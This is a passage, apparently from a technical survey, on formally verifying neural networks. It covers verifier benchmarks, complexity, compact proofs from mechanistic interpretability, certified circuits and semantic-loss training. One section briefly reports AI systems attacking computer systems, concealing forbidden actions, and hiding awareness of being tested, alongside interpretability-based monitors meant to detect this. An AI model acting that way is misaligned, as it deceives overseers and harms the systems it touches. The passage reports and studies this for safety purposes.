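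Larger networks need many splits. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree in which each branch fixes the signs of a few more neurons. The verifier recomputes the bounds on each branch and abandons the branch once the bounds rule out a counterexample. If it abandons every branch, it has proved the rule. With n undecided neurons, the signs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

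Verifiers often receive a series of similar problems about one network, and they normally start from scratch each time. Elsaleh and colleagues instead record *conflicts*, combinations of neuron signs that no counterexample can have. Each conflict is a small logical constraint on the neurons. It stays valid if the next problem has a smaller set of inputs or of forbidden outputs, but not necessarily if either set grows. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

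### Faults that random tests miss

Suppose the second unit has a bias of 0.1, so that y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.1). Both outputs are now positive whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by less than 0.1. At (0.55, 0.50), for example, both are 0.05. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the share that breaks the rule is

½ − ½ × 0.9² = 0.095

or 9.5%. Branch and bound finds the fault with one more split. When x₁ − x₂ is negative, y₁ is still 0. When it isn't, the second total can lie anywhere from −0.9 to 0.1, so the verifier splits on that sign too. If both totals are zero or more, the outputs are plain linear functions of the inputs, and a standard method for linear constraints finds a point such as (0.55, 0.50).

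A thousand random tests would almost certainly find this fault as well. With a bias of 0.0001, however, only about 0.01% of inputs break the rule, and the chance that 1,000 tests all miss them is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The 3/n bound is correct here but not much help, since it only limits the violation rate to 0.3%. Branch and bound needs the same three cases, because the size of the bias doesn't affect the number of splits.

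Testers can also run a directed search, repeatedly adjusting an input to bring the outputs closer to a violation. This works much better than random sampling but can also fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from such searches. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that combines a directed search with linear bounds, found none of them. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, found counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties.

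### Rules that compare several answers

The rule "not both" applies to two outputs of a single run, but many consistency rules apply to the answers a model gives to different inputs. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is the shop open?" should answer "no" to "Is the shop not open?", and a single run can't show whether it does.

Verifying each answer separately loses the connection between them. Take the simplest possible network, f(x) = x, with inputs from 0 to 1, and the rule that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Each output can be anything from 0 to 1, so separate bounds allow f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0 even when x′ is larger than x. The solution is to place two copies of the network side by side, with identical weights, and treat them as one network with the inputs x and x′. The verifier can then use the assumption x ≤ x′ and bound the difference directly:

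f(x′) − f(x) = x′ − x ≥ 0

Checking a rule that links two questions requires two copies of the network, and checking transitivity, which links three, requires three. If each copy has 20 undecided neurons, one copy has about a million combinations of signs, two have about a trillion, and three have about 10¹⁸. Good bounds eliminate most of these, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of copies.

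Until recently, the standard format for verification problems could not express such rules. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 of this format, VNN-LIB, released in 2026, lets a problem include several networks or several uses of the same one. Some of the competition's problems nevertheless compared two inputs. One set includes networks that help run databases and video streaming, for which a larger input should give a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set, although many of them only limit the size of a prediction error.

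*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that handles fairness rules, such as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when only a sensitive attribute of the person changes. A rule about paraphrases has the same form, because two inputs that differ only in an irrelevant way must get the same answer. However, it is difficult to define which inputs differ only in an irrelevant way.

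### Writing the rule down

All these proofs need a specification, and for many rules nobody knows how to write one. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci et al., 2026) uses the example of a classifier whose six outputs indicate which faces of a die are visible in a picture. Opposite faces are never visible together, so a short formula can list the impossible combinations of outputs. The inputs are harder to specify, because no formula defines "a picture of a die". Flinkow and colleagues therefore require the rule only for small changes to the pixels of each picture in a dataset, so a proof doesn't cover a new photograph.

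For an exclusion rule, one could avoid the problem by requiring every possible image to obey the rule, including random noise. This requirement is easy to state, and the proof for the opposed-pair network shows that the network meets it. But it is stricter than anyone needs, and a useful classifier could easily fail it.

The rule "Paris is not in two countries" is harder to verify. Its inputs are all the texts that raise the question of where Paris is, in any wording and any language. A language model receives these texts as sequences of token vectors, and the sequences with this meaning don't form a box or any other simple shape that a verifier could start from. The outputs are also hard to specify, since a model can place Paris in France without using the word "France".

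Narrower versions of the rule are possible, but they are either easy to check exhaustively or wrong about some inputs. One version could fix the question "Is Paris in X?", fill in each of the world's roughly 200 countries, and allow only "yes" or "no" as answers. This is precise, but it covers only about 200 inputs, and running them all is already a proof. A more general version could allow any ten tokens before the question. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this gives about 10⁴⁷ inputs for each country, and a proof would be a real achievement. But some of those inputs would begin with something like "In this novel, Paris is in Germany", which makes "yes" the right answer for Germany, and the rule as written would still count that answer as half of a violation.

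In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, researchers instead verify a small network that classifies sentences after a separate language model has turned them into vectors. The network has 128 hidden neurons and detects, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and paraphrases and took the smallest box that contains all of their vectors. Verification tools then check whether the network gives every point in the box the same class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in 662.

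These results cover boxes of vectors, which don't exactly match sets of sentences with the same meaning. A counterexample can be a point that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the vectors, so that model can give a sentence the wrong vector before the verified network receives it.

Another approach uses a second network to define the concept. In the main example of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a network f controls a car using pictures from its front camera. Because describing every stop sign in logic is infeasible, the method trains another network, g, to recognise them. The rule becomes "if g detects a stop sign, f slows the car down", which is a precise statement about the weights of both networks.

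A proof would establish that *f* behaves properly whenever *g* detects a sign. If *g* misses signs covered in snow, *f* can ignore them without breaking the rule. *g* can also detect signs that aren't there. A verifier searches all images, including ones no camera would produce, so it may well return a patch of noise that *g* mistakes for a stop sign. The paper recommends training *g* on different data from *f* to avoid systematic errors. This should reduce the mistakes they share, but both datasets could easily lack snow-covered signs.

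The method makes most sense when recognising a concept is much easier than the task itself, as is probably true of recognising stop signs and driving. It looks far less promising for a rule about where Paris is. A network that could tell whether any given text places Paris in France would itself have to be a capable language model, and people would have as much reason to doubt it as the model they wanted to verify.

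### How hard the problem is

Even with a perfect specification, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The usual proof turns 3-SAT into a verification problem. The competition includes 100 networks built in this way. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", a hidden unit can compute

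ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) = ReLU(B − A − C)

Each clause has a unit that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

An input of 0.5 makes both a variable and its negation half true, which could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfied. To rule this out, two more units for each input A compute ReLU(A) and ReLU(2A − 1). The first minus the second is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the network's second output sums these differences. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input brings the first output to 1 while the second stays at 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

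NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these networks, though some may have as many as 100 variables, and so about 10³⁰ assignments.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that a complete verifier must rely on a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. This does not follow from NP-completeness alone, since nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast methods. It needed an extra assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

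Verification is still NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT is valid however quickly 3-SAT can be solved. The hypothesis also implied that verifying some networks takes time exponential in their number of neurons, because a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with only c + 2v hidden units. The refutation invalidates that argument, but it doesn't make today's verifiers any faster. Using the faster 3-SAT algorithms behind the refutation would require translating networks into formulas, and encoding all the arithmetic could take far more variables than the network has neurons.

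Verifying transformers is at least as hard as verifying ordinary ReLU networks when the inputs are sets of vectors and the MLP layers use ReLU. A transformer whose attention layers add nothing is an ordinary ReLU network applied at each position, so transformers include all the hard cases. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this makes the problem no easier, and its exact difficulty is an open question. If the inputs are texts of limited length, a verifier could in principle try them all, but there are 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens.

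### What verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition is the best guide to the state of the art. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

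| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
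| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table. But each of those properties concerns small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel. Such changes probably leave the signs of most neurons fixed, so there are few cases to check. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, but their properties cover whole regions of flight situations, which is closer to what people usually mean by a rule. When researchers first studied these properties, some took days to check, and some checks never finished. The tools now had just under two minutes for each property.

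Most of the image properties require only that a small change to a picture leave its label the same. Even this can take a lot of computation to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 such problems, for networks trained to be provably robust, and left 2,994 unresolved.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer, with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier computes any bounds. Splitting the weights across two GPUs reduced the peak memory use of some networks by 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each neuron took more memory than the weights.

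Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Two linear upper bounds on their product are qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. At q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, but the first bound allows it to be 1. The second bound is exact there but equally loose at q = 0 and k = 1. Taking the smaller of the two would be better, but the result has a fold where q = k, so it isn't linear.

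Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the smaller of q and k as q − ReLU(q − k), since verifiers already have good ways to bound ReLU. The method gave tighter results on most of 1,400 problems, but these tested ten small sentiment classifiers on small changes to the vectors of some words. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also found tighter bounds, with larger improvements in deeper networks.

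The largest language model in these studies is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when the input vectors change slightly. The method widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor. At one size of change, a factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the examples, but tests found cases where the bounds were wrong. A factor of 2 removed these cases and lowered the share certified to 40%. A factor chosen because sampling no longer finds errors has been tested, but not proved safe. The 450 tests used only 150 different examples, so by the 3/n rule up to about 2% of such certificates could still be wrong. The property also covers only small changes around one text, which is far from a rule about facts.

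Tumlin and colleagues' verifier also has a sampling mode for networks too large to analyse exactly. This mode gives a probabilistic guarantee, which doesn't cover every input.

### From real numbers to a running program

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. Rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order in which a chip adds the terms, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

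Rounding a network's weights can make it break a rule. If a compressed copy of the opposed-pair network stores the second unit's −1 as −0.999, both outputs are about 0.0005 at the input (1, 0.9995). The proof for the original weights doesn't cover this copy. Tumlin and colleagues' verifier can treat each weight as a range instead of a single number. They used it to prove that 69 of 100 test images kept their labels despite 8-bit rounding error in one layer of an image classifier with five hidden layers. An earlier method could prove this for 13. The verifier doesn't yet model calculations carried out in low precision.

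Because rounding can affect whether an output counts as a counterexample, the competition in 2026 accepted outputs that missed the forbidden region by up to 0.0001. It didn't use these near misses to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Suppose the forbidden region for the correct opposed-pair network is "both outputs are at least 0.00001". For the input (0.5, 0.5), both outputs are 0, which is within the tolerance. One tool could earn full points for reporting this input as a counterexample, and another for a valid proof that none exists. Ladner and colleagues call the arrangement a compromise. One of the tools, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this doesn't guarantee the same results on different hardware.

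Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second overall.

A false claim of proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. This could be a major advance or a bug. It is impossible to tell which from the benchmark, because its designers had removed the properties for which they could find a counterexample. ACT's ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track are a reason for caution.

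One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a simpler, independent program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that such a proof records the tree of cases, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They propose merging neurons with similar ranges into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The full proof has two parts: one shows that the smaller network obeys the rule, and the other shows that its outputs include all of the original's. They expect this to make proofs much shorter, but they had not yet tested it.

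## Proofs that use an explanation of the weights

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't need an explanation of how a network works. Such an explanation can make a proof much shorter, as it did for the suppressor network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write such proofs for networks trained on data.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

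They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The network gives its answer at the position of the last number. Apart from small effects of word order, three 64 × 64 tables determine that answer, and each table is a product of the network's weight matrices.

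- The *attention table* S(q, t) gives the head's score for the number t when the last number is q.
- The *copying table* C(t, a) gives the effect on the logit of answer a when the head attends to t.
- The *direct table* D(q, a) gives the last number's own effect on that logit, through the residual stream.

For the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the head gives each number a share of attention αᵢ proportional to exp(S(t₄, tᵢ)). The shares add up to 1, and

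logit of a = α₁C(t₁, a) + α₂C(t₂, a) + α₃C(t₃, a) + α₄C(t₄, a) + D(t₄, a)

Gross and colleagues worked out what the tables do in one network and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention score hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 when t increases by 1, so 50 gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as 49. In the copying table, the entry for a number's own logit is about 22 higher than the average of the other entries. The direct table's entries are small, around 2.5. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

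For the input 12, 30, 50, 41, nearly all the attention goes to 50, which leads by about 22. An input such as 50, 49, 49, 49 is much harder. The single 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, or 3.4 units against 3 for the three 49s together. With these average figures, 50 leads 49 by only about 1.5, so the direct table could put 49 ahead.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network with this architecture, the calculation never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a network's weights therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

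In the brute-force proof, the calculation simply runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The *cubic* proof uses the formula for the logits to check far fewer inputs. Suppose the input is again 12, 30, 50, 41 and the rival answer is 49. The logit of 49 minus the logit of 50, multiplied by the positive number that softmax divides by, is a sum of four terms, one for each number in the input. The terms for 50 and 41 are the same in the inputs 12, 12, 50, 41 and 30, 30, 50, 41, so the total for the original input is halfway between the totals for these two. If 50 beats 49 on both, it also beats 49 on the original.

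The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are 87,360 such combinations, each in a few versions, and the proof assumes the worst possible order for each. The method somewhat underestimates the network's accuracy, because it counts an input as wrong if any of its simplified versions fails, even if the network gets the input itself right.

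The *sub-cubic* proofs rely on the explanation of what the tables do to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number far below the largest gets very little attention, whatever the last number is, so the proof can group these numbers and assume that each is as harmful as the worst of them. It also assumes the most harmful contribution from the direct table for any last number.

These worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose f is 5 in case A and 0 in case B, while g is between −5.1 and −4.9 in case A and between −0.1 and 0.1 in case B. Then f + g is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 5.1 = −5.1, which combines f from case B with g from case A. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this looseness by first adding g's average in each case to f. This sum is zero in both cases, and the remaining variation in g lowers the bound only to −0.1.

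The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many of the 16.8 million inputs the guarantee does not cover, except in the first row, where it shows how many answers are actually wrong.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Inputs not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 790,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 5.0 million |
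| Sub-cubic, adding separate minimums | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 10.9 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and loses another 25 points, which is not worthwhile for a vocabulary of 64. The reduction would be much larger for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, which has about 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion of two.

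Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers an explanation leaves unexplained, to be filled in by measurement. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, or 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

An error in the explanation can't make these proofs false, which is a major advantage over the statistical tests of the explanation of the 2-SAT network. If the attention table had not favoured larger numbers, the same calculation would have produced a low guarantee, perhaps zero.

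The guarantee can also be used to measure how good an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two contradictory published explanations of what appeared to be the same model. They compare four interpretability methods and call compact proofs a promising approach. Researchers could build a proof from each of two rival explanations and compare the proofs' lengths and guarantees, though a better guarantee might only mean that someone worked harder on that proof.

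### Why small errors ruin a bound

Gross and colleagues could describe the attention table almost completely with one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". By a standard measure, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. In one type of proof, networks with a more dominant pattern had better guarantees, and the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in those guarantees.

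The remainder is small but not zero, so a proof has to bound its effect. The direct way is to calculate the whole table and measure the remainder. To save operations, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each of the matrices that make up the table and bounding each error separately. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

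A proof that uses only the sizes of errors can greatly overestimate their total. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them sums over 32 dimensions three times, so each entry is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 products. If each product had an error of the same size with a random sign, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be about √32,768 ≈ 181 times a single error. The proof has to allow for all the signs agreeing, which makes the total 32,768 times a single error. This limit is about 181 times the typical total after only three multiplications, and a deep network has many more.

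Better algebra sometimes raises the accuracy a proof can guarantee. One proof that approximated the direct table guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 inputs. Adding the same amount to every logit never changes the answer, so only differences between entries matter. Proofs that used these differences guaranteed 63.3% with a similar approximation.

But this worked because the researchers found structure that the first proof had ignored. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why random errors cancel. If so, a person could understand the main algorithm perfectly and still have no short proof. Even in these tiny networks, they found no way to bound the copying table with less computation than multiplying out its matrices.

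### Average and universal guarantees

These figures are averages over the possible inputs. A network with a 95.3% guarantee could still fail every time on the same 790,000 inputs, and someone who wanted a wrong answer could always choose one of them.

An accuracy guarantee excludes every violation only if it exceeds

1 − 1/16,777,216 ≈ 99.999994%

because a network with a single wrong answer has exactly this accuracy. In general, if the least likely input has probability p, the guarantee must exceed 1 − p. No proof could reach this level for a network with even one wrong answer, since the universal claim would be false.

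Testing is a strong alternative to proof for bounding average accuracy. At the networks' true error rate, 10,000 random inputs would produce about eight mistakes, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 99.8%. The cubic proof guarantees only 95.3%. Its bound holds with certainty, but few users would prefer it for that reason alone.

The proof is probably more useful for identifying safe inputs. The cubic proof reaches 95.3% by counting the inputs on which it proves the answer correct, so the answer is guaranteed for every input in that set. A program could check whether a new input belongs to the set and withhold the answer if it doesn't. The same approach would suit an exclusion rule, because Gross and colleagues' general theorem allows any score, including one that is 1 when the output obeys the rule and 0 when it breaks it.

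### Certified circuits, attention heads and blocks

Later projects have certified explanations of larger and more realistic networks, but the certificates cover much smaller sets of inputs, and some are not proofs.

| Work | What the certificate covers | Networks | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | Accuracy is at least a given figure | One-layer transformers | All inputs, as an average |
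| Certified circuits | Part of a network gives nearly the same output as the whole | Image classifiers | Every point in small regions around chosen images |
| Certified attention | A head's most-attended token stays the same | BERT-tiny and GPT-2, up to 355 million parameters | Every point in small regions around chosen texts' vectors |
| Block certificates | A copy of each block reproduces recorded activations | Language models with up to 3 billion parameters | The recorded prompts |

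A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays the same. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. It connects a copy of the circuit and the full network to the same input, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in a given region of inputs. For circuits found by sampling, tiny changes to the input images broke this agreement.

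A proof can also cover every value the rest of the network could take on any input in a region, instead of fixing those values at constants. It then shows that the circuit's output on the chosen images doesn't depend much on those values.

A certified circuit may not be the only one in the network. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and the last is always 0. The repeated parts cancel, so the network's output is x₂. The first part alone gives that output. So does a second circuit, which combines one x₁ part with one "exactly one" part and shares no parts with the first. Removing either part of the second circuit changes its output, so a search that starts there and only removes parts would never find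 the first circuit.

The certificate is an intermediate step towards proving rule compliance. If the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most 0.1, and the circuit always keeps either A or B at least 0.2 below its threshold, the network can't switch on both A and B. Unlike in a compact proof, the verifier first has to analyse the whole network to certify the circuit, so the explanation doesn't shorten that proof. The explanation could save effort later if the circuit is small and people want to check many rules on it.

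*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) applies a similar idea to attention. It studies two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, 0.1 and 0.10, which earlier research had found to attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the paper tests whether its method can prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same when every number in the input vectors may change by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1. When the permitted change was 0.001, it succeeded on 95% of the sentences for head 0.10 and on none for head 0.1.

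The two heads therefore seem to differ in a way that examining one input at a time would miss. The lack of a certificate for head 0.1 doesn't prove that its attention shifts, since the bounds may be too loose. The proofs for the first layer are fully analytical, whereas those for deeper layers, like the next-token certificates, depend on an error estimate from sampling.

The regions are also extremely small. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another. No region of that size contains a second sentence, so a certificate for "Paris is in France" would not cover a sentence that differs by one word.

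*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) can be applied to the largest models because it requires much less than the other methods. A block is one layer's attention and MLP together. For each block, the method produces a separate implementation and a certificate recording how closely that implementation matched the original on certain prompts. Anyone with the files can rerun the comparison and check the figures. With the thresholds Andric typically uses for large models, a block can pass even if the separate implementation's output is noticeably off for 6% of the tokens.

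In the experiments, the separate implementation is a copy of the original weights, so it neither simplifies nor explains the block. The only errors come from differences in how the two programs carry out the same arithmetic. One GPT-2 certificate covers two prompts. On difficult prompts, the copy of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, predicted text almost exactly as well as the original.

Andric also proves a theorem that bounds how errors accumulate, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Let εᵢ be the largest error in block i, and let Lᵢ be the largest factor by which that block can magnify a difference between two inputs. Then the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the L values of all later blocks.

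Suppose there are 20 blocks, each with an error of 0.01. If no block magnifies differences, the total error is at most 0.2. If each block can double them, the limit rises to 0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 10,500, so errors can compound across layers too. Andric can't show that the blocks of real language models never magnify differences. The measured errors also come only from recorded prompts, while the theorem requires a limit for every input. Andric therefore disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs to a real language model.

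### Why the laboratories changed course

A proof like those of Gross and colleagues requires an explanation of almost everything that affects the output, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Anthropic's team had long aimed for such an account, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

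Much of this work involves detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

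The team has had more success with translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. According to Lindsey, Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

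Each of these descriptions covers the model's activations on one input. A description might reveal that the model is treating a pangolin as both a mammal and a reptile, which would be useful in a monitor. But it wouldn't show how the weights handle other animals, so a proof couldn't use it in place of an explanation of the algorithm.

### Could automation extend the method?

The change of priorities doesn't settle whether complete explanations are possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because they misinterpreted early evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and proposes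 using AI agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits at large scale.

Compact proofs would suit such agents unusually well. An agent's explanation may be careless or even deliberately misleading, but if the argument linking the calculation to the accuracy is sound, a bad explanation only lowers the accuracy that the proof guarantees. People would need to check only the proof, which a program can do. Gross and colleagues built 100 of their 102 strategies by combining a few options, a kind of search that is easy to automate. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are already making formal verification feasible for much more software. The AI-assisted verifier Vibecheck is a more direct example of AI speeding up this kind of work.

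Legible neurons fall far short of a proof, because a proof needs limits on their activity for every input. An explanation such as "this neuron responds to stories about the Titanic" only describes when the neuron is usually active. If 2% of the neurons in a layer of 25,000 are unexplained, a proof has to assume the worst case for those 500 neurons and for the weak, irregular activity of the rest.

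One result about this weak activity shows the gap between the two standards. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's company, Goodfire, cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises the loss by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's performance on typical text depends mostly on a small share of the activity. But the 2.9% is an average, and the removed activity might matter a great deal on a rare input. The reply also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

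Automation should make it much easier to find explanations and try out proofs, so compact proofs for somewhat larger networks on precisely defined tasks seem likely. It is less clear whether automation can overcome compounding errors. An AI system may well find a short reason for the errors to cancel if one exists, but searching won't help if there is none. Better proof search also doesn't provide a specification for a rule such as "Paris is not in two countries".

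Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement of proof by estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. The bounds would then grow more slowly, but the result would no longer be a proof. It could also miss the rare input on which the errors all add up in the same direction, and one such input is enough to break an exclusion rule.

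## Rules built into the training objective or the output layer

Developers who need a network to obey a rule can build it into the loss that training minimises or into a final layer that turns the network's scores into answers. Adding the rule to the loss makes violations rarer, but a final layer can make them impossible, and anyone can check this without examining the learned weights.

### A penalty for forbidden combinations

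Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a penalty called the semantic loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the combinations that the rule permits:

semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

Richardson and colleagues use the same probability in ModelLog to test finished models. Semantic loss uses it during training. Developers multiply the semantic loss by a chosen factor and add it to the ordinary loss.

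In the ModelLog example, with probabilities of 0.7 for "mammal" and 0.4 for "reptile", the total was 0.72 for "not both" and 0.54 for "exactly one", so the losses are −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33 and −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62.

Neither figure depends on what the animal is. Under "exactly one", raising the 0.7 and lowering the 0.4 reduces the loss, so the penalty alone raises the probability of the label that already scores higher, even if the animal is a lizard. Under "not both", lowering both probabilities also reduces the loss, and a network that gives both labels a probability of zero has a loss of zero.

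The semantic loss needs no correct answers, so a network can use it to learn from unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding a semantic loss for the rule that each image gets exactly one label raised the network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, the loss made almost no difference, since a network that fits all its labels already obeys the rule on those images.

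They also tried two harder rules. In one task, the network had to mark the shortest path between two given points in a small grid with some connections missing, and the rule was that the marked connections had to form a path between those points. In the other, it had to predict how a person ranks four types of sushi, and the rule was that the output had to be a valid ranking.

| Test result | Paths | Paths, with semantic loss | Rankings | Rankings, with semantic loss |
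|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output is correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
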